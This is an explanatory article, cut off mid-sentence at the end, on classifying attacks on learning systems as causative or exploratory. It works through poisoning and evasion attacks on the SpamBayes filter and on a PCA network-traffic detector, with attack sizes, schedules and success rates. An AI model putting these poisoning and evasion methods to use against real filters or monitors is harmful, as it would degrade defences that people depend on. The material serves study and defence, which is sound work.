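# Causative and exploratory attacks: sorting attacks on learning systems by what they change, not when they happen

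## What causative and exploratory attacks are

A causative attack on a machine-learning system changes what the system learns. An exploratory attack probes or exploits what the system has learned, without changing it. Barreno, Nelson and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, proposed the two terms in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (2006), using network intrusion detectors as their running example. *The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010) restated the distinction as a game between an attacker and a defender.

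Most later classifications instead sort attacks by whether they happen during a system's training or after its release. For a system that trains once and never changes again, the two ways of sorting give the same result. But many systems keep changing while people use them. A spam filter retrains on the mail it has received, a company updates its chatbot from users' ratings, and an AI agent (a program that carries out tasks for its user) writes notes that it reads back in a later session. Bad input to such a system may affect both its training and its use. Whether the Berkeley distinction fits these cases better than a division by stage depends on exactly what it distinguishes.

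### Learner, model and data

To build a spam filter, someone might gather several thousand messages and mark each one as spam or legitimate. A program then works out which words tend to appear in which kind of message, and produces a rule for labelling new mail. The marked messages are the training data, X. The program is the learner, H, and the rule it produces is the model, f, so f = H(X). (The Berkeley papers mostly call f a hypothesis or a classifier.) The evaluation data, E, is all the new mail the model has to label, in ordinary use as well as in tests.

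A common kind of learner picks, from a set of candidate functions, the one with the smallest value of

Σ ℓ(y, f(x)) + λρ(f)

The sum runs over the labelled examples (x, y) in X, ℓ measures how far the model's answer f(x) is from the true label y, ρ measures how complex f is, and λ sets how much weight that complexity gets.

A low error on X is a reason to expect a low error on E only if the two data sets resemble each other. Many learning methods rely on the assumption of stationarity, which is that training data and evaluation data come from the same probability distribution. Real mail drifts even when nobody is attacking, and an attacker who controls some of either data set can break the assumption on purpose. Barreno and colleagues call making learning work when stationarity fails "the crux of the secure learning problem". The distinction between causative and exploratory attacks closely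 matches whether the attacker breaks stationarity through X or through E.

### The three axes

The Berkeley scheme classifies attacks along three axes. Influence separates causative attacks from exploratory ones. Security violation is the kind of error the attacker wants. An integrity attack gets harmful input accepted as harmless, while an availability attack causes so many errors, usually by getting harmless input rejected, that people can no longer rely on the system. Specificity runs from targeted attacks, aimed at one particular input, to indiscriminate ones, for which any input in a broad class will do. Specificity is a spectrum in this scheme, but if it is split in two, the three axes give eight classes.

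Barreno and colleagues illustrated them with a spam filter. In their causative integrity attack, a spammer plans a campaign against a filter that retrains periodically on new messages. Before the campaign the spammer sends innocent-looking mail made of the same words. The pitch "What watch do you want? Really, buy it now!" becomes "Watch what you buy now! Do you really want it?" To a filter that only checks which words occur, the two are the same message, and once it has learned to accept one it will accept the other. The causative availability attack works the other way round: the attacker sends spam padded with everyday words, the filter comes to associate those words with spam, and legitimate mail starts to disappear. (The group had already carried out an attack of this type on SpamBayes, a real filter, in 2008.)

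The exploratory attacks in the same set of examples do not change the filter. To cause an integrity violation, a spammer replaces telltale words with synonyms or alters the headers until the message gets through. To cause an availability violation, the spammer sends out a campaign with the victim's address in the "From" line, and bounced messages, holiday replies and angry complaints flood the victim's inbox. This last example is unusual because nothing in it fools the model. The authors remark that exploratory availability attacks on learning components are uncommon, and suspect that an attacker who cannot influence the learning has easier ways to deny service.

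In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, Huang, Joseph and colleagues (2011) added a third kind of violation, privacy, in which the attacker extracts confidential information from the learner. On the influence axis, a privacy attack can be exploratory or causative. An attack is exploratory if the attacker only queries a published model to learn about the people in its training data. It becomes causative if the attacker also plants training examples to make the system reveal something about the other examples.

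### Two wordings of "exploratory"

Barreno and colleagues defined causative attacks in nearly the same way in both Berkeley papers, but they changed their definition of exploratory attacks. In 2006 they wrote that exploratory attacks use "other techniques, such as probing the learner or offline analysis, to discover information". In 2010 they wrote that these attacks "exploit misclassifications but do not affect training".

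Discovering information and exploiting a misclassification are different activities. A spammer who sends a thousand variants of a message to map out what the filter accepts is discovering information, while one who guesses right the first time exploits a misclassification but discovers very little. An attacker might also recover private training data from a model that never makes a mistake, and so has no misclassifications to exploit. The 2006 wording suits that case better. Huang and colleagues used it when they added privacy, and clarified that the information may concern the training data. *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (Biggio, Nelson and Laskov, 2012) instead describes exploratory attacks simply as exploitation of the classifier.

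All versions of the definition agree that an exploratory attack does not alter training. "Exploratory" therefore covers every attack that isn't causative, including spying on a model and evasion (crafting an input that an unchanged model gets wrong). Barreno (2008), in *Evaluating the Security of Machine Learning Algorithms*, gave a reason for treating causative attacks as the more distinctive kind: only a system that learns can learn the wrong thing, whereas many kinds of system perform badly on cleverly altered input.

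### The two games

The games in the 2010 paper make the difference exact. In the exploratory game:

1. The defender chooses a learner H.
2. The attacker chooses A_E, a procedure for shaping the evaluation data.
3. A training set X comes from a distribution P_T, which the attacker does not influence.
4. The learner produces the model, f = H(X).
5. The attacker's procedure produces a distribution P_E = A_E(X, f), and the evaluation set E comes from P_E.
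6. The players incur the cost of the model's answers, which is the sum of C(x, f(x), y) over all (x, y) in E.

In the notation A_E(X, f), the attacker can take into account both the training data and the finished model. How much the attacker knows varies with the setting, and at one extreme the attacker knows everything. In many cases the attacker can send inputs to the model and observe its answers, which Barreno and colleagues call a probing attack. An attacker with enough prior knowledge may not need to probe.

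The causative game differs from the exploratory game in one move. At step 2 the attacker chooses A_T as well as A_E, and at step 3 the distribution P_T comes from A_T. The attacker therefore influences X, and through X the model f = H(X). This lets the attacker cause the model to make errors, instead of having to find errors it already makes, as in the exploratory game.

Newsome, Karp and Song's attack on Polygraph, a virus detector that learned signatures from samples, uses both procedures together. The attacker first puts the same irrelevant features into all the malicious samples that the detector trains on (A_T), so the signature that H produces requires those features. The attacker then releases malicious programs without them (A_E), and the detector lets them pass.

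An attacker can do damage by controlling only part of the training data. Kearns and Li proved in 1993 that an attacker with arbitrary control over a fraction ε/(1 + ε) of the training examples can in general prevent a learner from reliably reaching an error rate of ε. For a target error rate of 10 per cent, that is about 9 per cent of the examples.

The influence axis determines which moves the attacker has. The other two axes determine what the attacker gains from them: an integrity attacker gains most from false negatives, and a targeted attacker gains most from errors on a few inputs. Huang and colleagues say the same of their own version, a single game in which the training procedure goes unused when the attack is exploratory. Influence therefore describes the attacker's capability, and placing an attack on this axis requires knowing what the attacker can reach, not what the attacker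 wants.

### Playing more than once

Both games above are one-shot. Barreno and colleagues also describe an iterated game, in which the same game repeats. Each player knows what happened in earlier rounds and tries to minimise their total cost across all rounds. According to Barreno, a one-shot game suits an attacker who wants to get a single spam message through, while an iterated game suits one who wants to keep getting through. Over many rounds, an attacker can benefit from early moves that bring no immediate gain.

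The definition of the iterated game leaves open what happens to the data between rounds, but the surrounding texts fill the gap. The 2010 paper allows a classifier to alternate between training and evaluation, retraining on some or all of the old and new data. In the dissertation, Barreno draws the flow of data as a diagram and explains in the caption that a learner merges E into X when it retrains. For a learner that keeps everything, round k then leads to round k + 1 like this:

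X(k+1) = X(k) ∪ E(k), and f(k+1) = H(X(k+1))

Anyone who supplies part of E in one round also supplies part of X for the next. An attacker with only A_E therefore gains a form of A_T without breaking into anything. For example, a spam filter labels a message and later learns from it, whether or not the sender intended the second use.

This acquired A_T is usually weaker than the one in the formal game. Barreno and colleagues assume that the learner can get true labels for its training data, for instance from a person who sorts the messages by hand, so the attacker writes the message but does not choose its label. But Huang and colleagues point out that in most retrained systems, the previous model selects or labels some of the next model's training data. An attacker who can fool the current model can therefore partly influence what the next one learns from.

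### Which defences go with which class

In 2006, Barreno and colleagues used the classification to suggest defences against each class of attack. They called this part of the paper speculative and left the effectiveness of the defences to future research.

| | Targeted | Indiscriminate |
|---|---|---|
| Causative | Regularisation, randomisation | Regularisation |
| Exploratory | Information hiding; also randomisation for integrity attacks | Information hiding |

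Regularisation is the term λρ(f) in the formula for the learner. It penalises complicated models, which makes f depend less on fitting the data exactly, so planted examples change it less. Randomisation sets the model's decision boundary (the line between what it accepts and what it rejects) partly at random. An attacker who needs to push the boundary past a particular point, but can't see exactly where the boundary lies, must do more work to be sure of succeeding. Information hiding keeps the attacker from learning things such as the training data or the features the model uses.

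The two kinds of attack are also detected differently. To catch a causative attack, the paper suggests testing the newly trained model on a reserved set of known intrusions and checking whether it misses suspiciously many. For a naive exploratory attack, it suggests watching for a sudden cluster of inputs close to the decision boundary, which could be a sign of probing.

These defences have drawbacks. Randomisation raises the ordinary error rate, and a heavily regularised learner adapts less well to genuine changes in the data. Still, the table shows why it matters to classify an attack correctly. A defender who mistakes a causative attack for an exploratory one may work to keep the filter's features secret while the attacker's mail keeps entering the training set.

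### Role and date

On this account, the influence axis concerns how data is used, not when it arrived. H can build a model from the data, or f can receive it as a query.

The stage axis, by contrast, sorts attacks by whether the attacker mounts them during training or during deployment, when the system is in use. On this axis, a message that reaches a working spam filter counts as deployment, even if the filter learns from it that night.

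Sorting attacks by what they change gives the same result as sorting them by when they happen if learning stops before use begins, because all of X then arrives before any of E. The same is true within a single round of the Berkeley games, where X comes before f and f comes before E. The two can differ when rounds repeat, so someone who read only the one-shot games could reasonably take "causative" to mean "early".

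The Berkeley group's 2006 paper already has a short passage on online learners, which train continuously. Barreno and colleagues wrote that such a learner changes its prediction function over time by definition, "so an adversary has the opportunity to shape this change", and that gradual causative attacks may be hard to detect. The one attack they analysed mathematically is of this type. A detector draws a sphere around normal data and keeps retraining on whatever it has accepted as normal. The attacker places points at the edge of the sphere, round after round, and gradually moves the sphere towards an intrusion that the detector used to reject. Barreno and colleagues class the attack as causative even though the detector is in operation the whole time.

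Some of the group's own wording sorts the attacks by when they happen. In the introduction to the dissertation, Barreno describes exploratory attacks as ones that "take place post-training". Huang and colleagues likewise write of mischief during the "training (including periodic re-training) and classification stages", although periodic retraining extends the first stage well into the system's working life. The group does not seem to have separated what an attack changes from when it happens as a matter of principle. The separation follows from their games once one adds retraining, but they did not always write as if it did.

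A more serious difficulty is that the original definitions depend on the phrase "training data". Its meaning is clear for a filter that retrains every night, where the training data is whatever H reads, but much less clear for a system that adjusts itself while it answers, or one that stores text and retrieves it later.

### A test for carry-over

For such systems, it helps to ask whether the attacker's input changes how the system answers someone else's input, a test that does not mention training. If it does, this carry-over is a sign of causative influence. If the attacker's input affects only the answer to itself, the attack is exploratory. Neither the test nor the term "carry-over" comes from the Berkeley papers, which define causative attacks by control over training data.

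By this test, a spammer who gets a message through by replacing telltale words with synonyms is making an exploratory attack, because everyone else's mail receives the label it would have received anyway. Sending spam padded with everyday words for the filter to retrain on is a causative attack, because a stranger's invoice may then land in the junk folder. The watch seller is a slightly harder case, because the planted messages serve only to let the seller's own later spam through. But this attack is also causative, because the same pitch would get through if somebody else sent it.

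Carry-over is different from overloading a service. Some spam filters analyse the images in a message, which takes far longer than reading text. Barreno and colleagues note that an attacker could send such a filter so many images that other people's mail is late or never arrives. The model would still give those people's messages the same labels as before, and the test depends on the content of the model's answers, not their timing. The disruption also ends once the backlog clears.

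Barreno and colleagues describe a case where the test and their classification disagree. An intrusion prevention system has learned to recognise intrusions and blocks any machine that sends one. An attacker sends intrusions that appear to come from an innocent machine, so the system blocks that machine and refuses its legitimate traffic from then on. This is clearly carry-over, because the later refusals result from what the attacker supplied. Barreno and colleagues still list the attack as exploratory, which is correct by their definition because the attacker never touched the training data and the model f is the same as before. The attack instead changed a list of blocked addresses that the system keeps alongside the model.

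So the test is broader than the definition, because it covers everything a system retains from its inputs, not only what passes through H into f. The two agree when only the model persists, as in a simple spam filter. They can disagree when a system also keeps lists, notes or records outside the model. We then have to decide whether "what the system has learned" means the model alone or everything that shapes its later answers.

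## A spam filter retrained on the mail it receives

SpamBayes is a simple filter of this kind, in which only the model persists. People had downloaded it more than 700,000 times by 2008. That year, *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, by Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, showed that an outsider could make the filter useless just by sending it email.

### How SpamBayes scores a message

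SpamBayes breaks a message into tokens, which are mostly words but include parts of web addresses and headers. It notes whether a token occurs, not how many times. In training, it counts the spam messages and the legitimate messages that contain a token w, and computes

p(w) = a / (a + b)

Here a is the share of the training spam that contains w, and b is the share of the legitimate mail that contains it. A score near 1 indicates spam, and a score near 0 indicates legitimate mail.

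The method goes back to an online article by Paul Graham, which Robinson, in *A Statistical Approach to the Spam Problem*, adapted. Robinson's version pulls the scores of rare words towards the middle. If n training messages contain w, its adjusted score under SpamBayes's default settings is

q(w) = (0.5 + n·p(w)) / (1 + n)

A word that has turned up only once, in a spam message, therefore scores 0.75 instead of 1.

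To label a new message, SpamBayes picks up to 150 of its tokens, taking those with scores furthest from 0.5 and leaving out any between 0.4 and 0.6. It pools the scores of these k tokens by Fisher's method, a standard way of combining independent significance tests:

S = 1 − χ²₂ₖ(−2 Σ ln q(w))

L = 1 − χ²₂ₖ(−2 Σ ln(1 − q(w)))

I = (1 + S − L) / 2

Here χ²₂ₖ is the cumulative distribution function of the chi-squared distribution with 2k degrees of freedom. S is near 1 if the tokens look like spam, and L is near 1 if they look legitimate. The filter labels the message legitimate if I is at most 0.15, spam if I is above 0.9, and "unsure" otherwise. Nelson and colleagues consider "unsure" nearly as bad as "spam" for legitimate mail, because the user then has to search for the message or put up with a filter that saves no time.

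### What a hundred messages do to one word

Spam changes over time, so a filter needs regular retraining. Nelson and colleagues imagine an organisation that retrains SpamBayes about once a week on all the mail its staff have received. Their attacker can write anything in the body of a message but can't choose the headers, and every attack message enters the training set labelled as spam. The labelling restriction makes the attack more realistic, because the messages really are spam and the attack works even if an employee labels them correctly by hand.

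Suppose the filter has trained on 5,000 legitimate messages and 5,000 spam messages. The word "invoice" occurs in 40 of the legitimate ones (0.8 per cent) and 2 of the spam ones (0.04 per cent), so

p = 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.8) ≈ 0.05

An attacker now sends 100 messages containing the word, and the organisation retrains. "Invoice" occurs in 102 of 5,100 spam messages, which is 2 per cent, and the share for legitimate mail is the same as before:

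p = 2 / (2 + 0.8) ≈ 0.71

The adjustment for rare words makes little difference here: q goes from 0.058 to 0.713.

Suppose a legitimate message has ten tokens that SpamBayes can use, all with the same history as "invoice". Before the attack, the message's score I is practically 0. If the attack messages contain all ten tokens, I rises to 0.897, just short of the spam threshold, and SpamBayes labels the message "unsure". With twenty such tokens, I is about 0.93 and SpamBayes labels the message spam, although its sender has done nothing different.

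The scores of common words are harder to change. A word that occurs in 2,500 of the legitimate messages and 500 of the spam ones only goes from 0.17 to 0.19 after the same attack. A word that has appeared once, in a legitimate message, goes from 0.25 to 0.99. But as Huang and colleagues note, rare words are also less likely to appear in the mail the attacker wants to block.

### Dictionary attacks and focused attacks

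An attacker has no reason to stop at one word, because adding another doesn't change the scores of the others, and a higher word score generally raises the score of every message that contains the word. The ideal attack message would therefore contain every token that could occur in the victim's mail. Nobody can send such a message, but an attacker can approximate it by sending a whole dictionary. Nelson and colleagues call this the dictionary attack, and its purpose is to block so much legitimate mail that the victim gives up on the filter.

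The focused attack aims to block one particular message. A contractor who wants to block a rival's bid might send spam containing the names of the rival company, its products and its employees. The attacker has to guess the words in the target message but can leave out the rest of the dictionary.

Nelson and colleagues tested both attacks on the TREC 2005 corpus, a public collection of 92,189 emails (52,790 spam and 39,399 legitimate) based on mail from the company Enron. For the dictionary attack they started from training sets of 10,000 messages, half of them spam. They took their attack words from an English dictionary or from Usenet, a network of online discussion groups. With 101 attack messages, about 1 per cent of the training set, the Usenet version caused the filter to misclassify 36 per cent of legitimate mail. Nelson (2010), in *Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial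 Environments*, reported results for four versions at the same level of contamination:

| Contents of each attack message | Legitimate mail misclassified |
|---|---|
| Every possible token (simulated) | 96% |
| 90,000 most frequent Usenet words | 37% |
| 25,000 most frequent Usenet words | 19% |
| 98,568 words of the Aspell English dictionary | 18% |

The Aspell dictionary is the longest of the three real lists but does the least damage, because it leaves out the slang and misspellings that are common in people's email. About 16,100 of its words occur somewhere in the TREC emails, compared with about 26,600 of the 90,000 Usenet words.

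The 1 per cent attack is larger than it sounds because each message is enormous. Nelson and colleagues point out that at 2 per cent (204 messages), the Usenet attack contained about 6.4 times as many tokens as the original training set. A filter could refuse to learn from very long messages, but Nelson replies that the attacker could then split the dictionary across more, shorter messages.

The 2008 experiments tested the focused attack on 20 randomly chosen targets, using inboxes of 5,000 messages. With 300 attack messages, an attacker who guessed 30 per cent of a target's tokens changed the label of 60 per cent of the targets. With 100 attack messages and an even chance of guessing each token, the attacker changed the label of 32 per cent. Nelson later ran 200 focused attacks, on 20 targets in each of ten rounds, using inboxes of 10,000 messages and only targets with more than 100 tokens.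 An attacker who knew half of a target's tokens needed 101 attack messages to get it labelled "spam" or "unsure" more than 90 per cent of the time.

### Testing each message before learning from it

Nelson and colleagues also proposed a defence called Reject On Negative Impact (RONI). The defender trains one filter on a small sample of trusted mail and another on the same sample plus the candidate message, then tests both on messages whose true labels the defender knows. If the second filter does clearly worse, the defender leaves the candidate out of the training set.

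In a small trial in 2008, RONI caught every dictionary attack message and rejected none of 120 ordinary spam messages. Barreno and colleagues ran a larger test in 2010, with inboxes of about 1,000 messages. They averaged the damage each candidate message did over three pairs of training and quiz sets, and rejected the message if that average was more than three standard deviations worse than the median for ordinary mail. RONI again caught every dictionary attack message. When the Usenet attack contaminated 1 per cent of the inbox, the filter recognised only 47 per cent of legitimate mail as legitimate without RONI, and 95 per cent with it.

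RONI mostly failed to stop the focused attack. Even when the attacker knew every token of the target, RONI removed only a quarter of the attack messages, and 79 per cent of the targets were still classified as "spam" or "unsure". Barreno and colleagues suggest that this is because a focused attack affects how the filter classifies one future message, and the quiz set probably contains nothing like that message.

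RONI has drawbacks even when nobody is attacking. On clean mail it threw out about 3 per cent of the training messages. The filter's accuracy on legitimate mail fell from 98 per cent (97 elsewhere in the paper) to 95, while its accuracy on spam rose from 80 per cent to 87. The larger drawback is computing time. With three pairs of sets and 100 quiz messages in each, every candidate requires three newly trained filters and 300 test classifications, and in the paper's unoptimised experiments training took about a hundred times as long. The paper also raises the concern that RONI might reject the first examples of a new kind of spam, and leaves open whether the defence's benefits outweigh its drawbacks in practice.

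On the SpamBayes mailing list, one contributor thought RONI might be worth implementing against the less targeted attack. Van Gasse (2008), in *interesting paper*, replied that he already did something similar intuitively when he trained his filter by hand.

### Good words

Most spammers who pad their messages with innocent words are trying to get those messages delivered, not to ruin the filter. In *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (2005), Lowd and Meek measured how many added words this takes, using two filters trained on mail that Hotmail users had labelled. One was a naive Bayes filter, which adds up evidence from separate words much as SpamBayes does. The other was a maximum entropy filter, which sets its word weights jointly to separate spam from legitimate mail.

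An attacker with no access to the filter can use public collections of text to pick words that are common in ordinary English but rare in spam. In the best case, adding about 112 such words got half of the blocked spam past the naive Bayes filter, and about 149 did the same against the maximum entropy filter. An attacker who can send test messages needs fewer words. The attacker starts with one message that the filter blocks and one that it accepts, then changes them a word at a time until they are nearly identical but the filter still blocks one and accepts the other. The attacker can then add single words to the blocked message to find which ones get it accepted. Lowd and Meek used about 62,000 test messages to cut the number of words needed against naive Bayes to 29, and about 69,000 to cut it to 9 against maximum entropy.

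Suppose a spammer sends an advertisement for watches to the inbox in the earlier example and pads it with "invoice" and other words typical of the organisation's mail. "Invoice" still scores about 0.05, so it lowers the advertisement's score. This is an exploratory attack because it has no effect on anybody else's mail.

A dictionary attack message containing the same word could arrive in the same inbox on the same afternoon. Sorting attacks by stage puts both messages under deployment, but only the sender of the dictionary message wants the filter to change.

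### Whether intent or effect decides

At the end of the week, the organisation retrains the filter on everything, including the watch advertisement. If an employee has marked the advertisement as spam, it raises the score of "invoice" just as a dictionary attack message would, because the learner H works from counts, which don't depend on the sender's intent. One such advertisement raises the score from 0.05 to 0.07, and a hundred raise it to 0.71.

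If nobody corrects the label, retraining moves the scores the other way. *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (Graham-Cumming, 2006) describes a "train-on-everything" mode, in which a filter retrains on every message and uses its own verdict as the label. An advertisement that gets through then counts as legitimate mail, which lowers the spam scores of the words in it. Suppose "watches" had appeared in 40 spam messages and 2 legitimate ones, the reverse of "invoice". A hundred successful advertisements for watches would lower the word's score from 0.95 to 0.29, and the next spammer to sell watches would need less padding.

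There is some evidence that evasion had already changed real filters. When Lowd and Meek padded spam with random dictionary words, the words made it look more like spam. They cite Graham-Cumming's explanation that so much spam already contained random words that such words had become a sign of spam. The senders had presumably added them to get past filters, but had helped train the filters to recognise spam. Lowd and Meek recommended retraining for this reason. Their stronger attack initially made the naive Bayes filter block 87 per cent less spam. After they retrained it on examples of the attack, it blocked slightly more than it had originally.

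Training a filter on padded spam can also harm it. Graham-Cumming reviews a 2004 experiment in which Stern, Mason and Shepherd added common English words to the spam they used to train and test a filter. The share of messages labelled "spam" that were spam fell from 84 to 67 per cent in one test and from 94 to 84 per cent in another. Someone trying to get past a filter could have sent the same messages.

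It is often impossible to establish whether an attacker meant to alter the training, so intent can't reliably separate causative attacks from exploratory ones. Nelson reproduces several emails that colleagues received, including one from July 2007 with the subject "commodious delouse corpsman". It consists of unrelated, mostly rare words and advertises nothing. It might be part of a dictionary attack, a spammer's test, or an advertisement that lost its link, but a filter that trains on it as spam will learn the same thing in each case.

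An attack can weaken the filter even when users label its messages as spam. Nelson tested a "pseudospam" attack, in which a spammer sends harmless-looking text under the headers of a future spam campaign, hoping that users will let it into the training set as legitimate mail. When they did, and these messages made up 1 per cent of the set, the filter missed more than 80 per cent of the campaign's spam, compared with about 10 per cent without the attack. Nelson then assumed that users labelled the messages as spam. As the number of attack messages grew, the share of ordinary spam that the filter failed to label as spam still rose to nearly 15 per cent.

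The other two Berkeley axes cover what the attacker wants. Graham-Cumming also sorts attacks by aim: type I attacks try to get spam delivered, and type II attacks try to get legitimate mail blocked. Good word attacks are type I and don't change the filter. But Graham-Cumming also devised a type I attack that does. The attacker floods the filter with spam messages that each contain one random eight-letter word, so that every real spam word becomes a smaller share of the total. It took 341,700 of these messages to get 101 advertisements through, so the attack was hardly practical. Although it has the same aim as a good word attack, it is clearly causative.

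The influence axis describes the attacker's capability. Taken literally, this would make all spam sent to a retrained filter causative, because every sender can influence the training data. Yet Nelson and colleagues list good word attacks as exploratory because they "do not influence training", which is true only if the filter never trains on the messages or has not yet done so. Classifying attacks by their effect avoids this conflict. The watch advertisement is exploratory when f labels it and causative once H has learned from it, so the classification applies to each use of the message rather than to the message itself.

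Ordinary mail also changes the filter, but sending a newsletter need not count as an attack. Intent can determine whether something is an attack, and effect can determine which kind it is. RONI already measures only a message's effect on the filter, regardless of who sent it or why. When Barreno and colleagues ran RONI on clean mail, the messages it rejected came from people who were not attacking the filter, and the filter caught more spam without those messages.

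Attacks also differ in how much they change the filter. A single padded advertisement moves the score of "invoice" by two hundredths, which will hardly ever change the label on anyone's mail, while a hundred can send a real invoice to the spam folder. The carry-over test checks the filter's labels, so it will usually find no change after the first advertisement and some change well before the hundredth. If RONI keeps a dictionary attack message out of the training set, the filter never changes, and the message is at most an attempted causative attack.

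## A network monitor retrained each week on traffic it accepted

SpamBayes can get labels from the people who read the mail, but a system that monitors a large network often has to learn from unlabelled traffic. Lakhina, Crovella and Diot designed one in 2004 to detect sudden surges, including those caused by denial-of-service attacks, in which an attacker floods a victim with traffic. In *Antidote* (2009), Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues studied how an attacker could train such a detector to miss a flood, and developed a replacement that is harder to mislead. Nelson describes the experiments in detail.

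### How the detector learns normal traffic

The experiments used data from Abilene, the backbone of an American research network. Traffic could enter at any of its 12 main nodes and leave at any of them, which makes 144 possible flows. Every five minutes the detector receives only the total volume on each of 54 links, not the volume of each flow. The links are the two directions of each of the 15 connections between nodes, plus one link into and one link out of the network at each node. A week produces 2,016 measurements of 54 numbers each.

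These numbers tend to rise and fall together, because traffic follows daily and weekly cycles and each flow usually crosses several links. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds such patterns. It subtracts the mean from the measurements, then finds the direction in 54-dimensional space along which they vary most. It next finds the direction of greatest variation at right angles to the first, and so on. On Abilene, four directions account for most of the variation, and the detector treats movement along them as normal. Whatever part of a new measurement x these directions can't account for is the residual. The detector raises an alarm if

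‖P(x − c)‖² > Q

Here c is the mean of the training measurements, P removes the part of x − c that lies along the normal directions, and Q is a threshold calculated from the training data. Traffic on a busy afternoon can be far from the mean and still leave a small residual, because the load on the links rises in the usual proportions. A flood along one flow adds traffic only to the links on its route, so it normally leaves a large residual.

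### Extra traffic in one training week

Suppose an attacker plans to flood a particular flow. The attacker controls some machines, or a router, where that flow enters the network, and can add traffic but can't delay or delete anybody else's. While the detector is collecting training data, the attacker sends junk traffic, or "chaff", along the same flow. PCA models normal traffic using the directions with large variance, and intermittent chaff adds variance in the direction of the attacked flow. The normal directions tilt towards that flow, so the detector treats part of any later surge along it as normal.

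If there is only one normal direction, at an angle φ to the direction of the attacked flow, a surge of size F leaves a residual of size F sin φ. The residual is the whole surge at 90 degrees and half of it at 30 degrees, so at 30 degrees the attacker can send a flood twice as large for the same residual.

Nelson compared attackers who knew different amounts about the traffic. An uninformed attacker adds a fixed amount of chaff at random times. A locally informed attacker sees the current volume on the link where the chaff enters, and adds chaff only when that volume exceeds a chosen level, usually the average. The further the volume exceeds that level, the more chaff the attacker adds, which makes the peaks higher. A globally informed attacker knows the traffic on every link, including future traffic. No real attacker could know this, but Nelson included the case to measure how much damage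 chaff could do.

For the one-week attack, Nelson trained the detector on one week of Abilene traffic from August 2004 and tested it on the next, choosing the two weeks on which the detector worked best. The test simulated a flood on each of the 144 flows in each five-minute interval. Without chaff, 3.67 per cent of the floods escaped detection. When chaff raised the average traffic on the affected links by 10 per cent, 28 per cent escaped for the locally informed attacker and 38 per cent for the globally informed one. With 20 per cent more traffic, the detector was close to guessing at random at any alarm threshold.

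An attacker does not always need chaff. Even after training on clean data, the detector was consistently weak on two flows between Chicago and Los Angeles. Flooding one of them is an exploratory attack, because it exploits an existing weakness. Adding chaff is causative, because it creates a similar weakness on a flow the attacker chooses. It passes the carry-over test because a flood along that flow becomes harder to detect no matter who sends it.

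### The Boiling Frog attack

Operators retrain this kind of detector regularly, for example once a week, because normal traffic changes over time. A patient attacker can therefore spread the chaff over many weeks and avoid a sudden 10 per cent rise in traffic, which may attract attention. Nelson calls this Boiling Frog poisoning, after the folk tale that you can boil a frog by heating the water slowly.

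The operator in these experiments takes a sensible precaution: before retraining, the operator throws out every measurement that the current detector has flagged as an anomaly. If E(k) is the traffic in week k and f(k) is the detector in use that week, then

X(k+1) = {x in E(k) : f(k) accepts x}, and f(k+1) = H(X(k+1))

Each model therefore selects the data that trains its successor. The attack uses this loop as follows:

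1. Week 1 contains no chaff, and the operator trains f(2) on it.
2. In week 2 the attacker adds a little chaff. The detector f(2) flags some of it and accepts the rest.
3. The operator throws out what f(2) flagged and trains f(3) on the remainder, including the accepted chaff. The normal directions tilt slightly towards the attacked flow.
4. In week 3 the attacker adds slightly more chaff. Because f(3) has learned from the chaff of week 2, it accepts most of the larger amount too.
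5. The cycle repeats until the attacker stops sending chaff and launches the flood.

Nelson tested weekly growth factors of 1.01, 1.02, 1.05 and 1.15. At 1.15, the share of floods that escaped detection rose from 3.67 per cent to more than 70 per cent in three weeks. At 1.05, it reached 50 per cent in the same time. At 1.02, it was above 50 per cent after ten weeks. The attack worked at 1.01 too, but took even longer.

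To reach 50 per cent in a single week, the attacker would have to raise traffic by about 18 per cent at once. Nelson contrasts this with the 5 per cent schedule, but three weeks of 5 per cent growth leave traffic on the attacked links about 16 per cent above its original level, so the slow attack saves little traffic in total. Its main advantage is that each week looks much like the one before.

These multi-week results come from simulated traffic whose overall pattern stayed the same from week to week. The real Abilene traffic changed so much that the detector often performed badly even without an attack. Nelson argues that steady traffic is the ideal case for PCA, so a detector that fails there is unlikely to be safe on a real network. That is a good reason to take the mechanism seriously, but the number of weeks might be quite different in practice.

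### Why no single week looks like an attack

At the three lower growth rates, the detector rejected only about 5 per cent of the chaff each week. At 1.15 it rejected more at first, but after about a month it had learned from so much chaff that its rejection rate fell to the same level, even though the attacker was sending more than ever.

The detector compares new traffic with what it learned from the previous week, which already contained nearly as much chaff. Comparing weeks further apart would reveal more. An operator could keep a fixed set of simulated floods, including some along every flow, and test each new model on it. Under the 1.05 schedule, the share of missed floods would rise from about 4 per cent to 50 per cent in three weeks, although no individual measurement had looked alarming.

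This attack is hard to place on the stage axis. Chaff that arrives in week 5 is both deployment input for f(5) and training data for f(6). Calling the chaff a training-stage attack therefore requires naming a new training stage every week, each coinciding with a week of ordinary use. On the influence axis, the final flood, like the padded watch advertisement, is exploratory when it gets past the current detector and causative if the operator then trains next week's model on it.

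Huang and colleagues point out that a model can also influence its successor through people. SpamBayes users tend to notice and correct spam in their inbox, but most are less likely to notice a legitimate message in the spam folder. The filter's errors thus affect which corrections it receives, a problem that can also arise when a company trains a chatbot on users' ratings.

### How much the past should count

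The Abilene detector discards data older than a week. Keeping more of it would make the detector harder to mislead, and the sphere detector in the Berkeley group's 2006 paper shows by how much. The sphere has radius R and is centred on the mean of the accepted data. If the target lies a distance D outside the sphere, the attacker has to move the mean by D by adding points on the sphere's edge.

Suppose the detector starts with n points and retrains after every new one. If it keeps all its data, the i-th attack point is one of n + i points, each with equal weight, so it moves the mean by R/(n + i). After m attack points, the mean has moved by

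R [1/(n + 1) + 1/(n + 2) + … + 1/(n + m)] ≈ R ln(1 + m/n)

Setting this equal to D gives

m ≈ n(e^(D/R) − 1)

Now suppose that each new point enters with weight 1/n, however many points came before it, and that the detector scales down the weight of older data to make room. Every attack point then moves the mean by R/n, and the attacker needs

m = nD/R

With n = 1,000 and D = 3R, the attacker needs about 19,000 points if the detector keeps everything, and 3,000 if it gradually forgets.

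The first formula agrees with a bound that Nelson and Joseph published in 2006. In *Online Anomaly Detection under Adversarial Impact* (2010), Kloft and Laskov proved it in another way and derived the second formula. They found that the average result is the same if the detector makes room by deleting an old point at random. Deleting the old point closest to the new one preserves more of the variety in the data, but in their simulations the mean still moved at a steady rate, and it moved faster when the data had more dimensions.

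The number of retrainings matters too. Nelson gives a more general bound for a detector that keeps everything and retrains T times:

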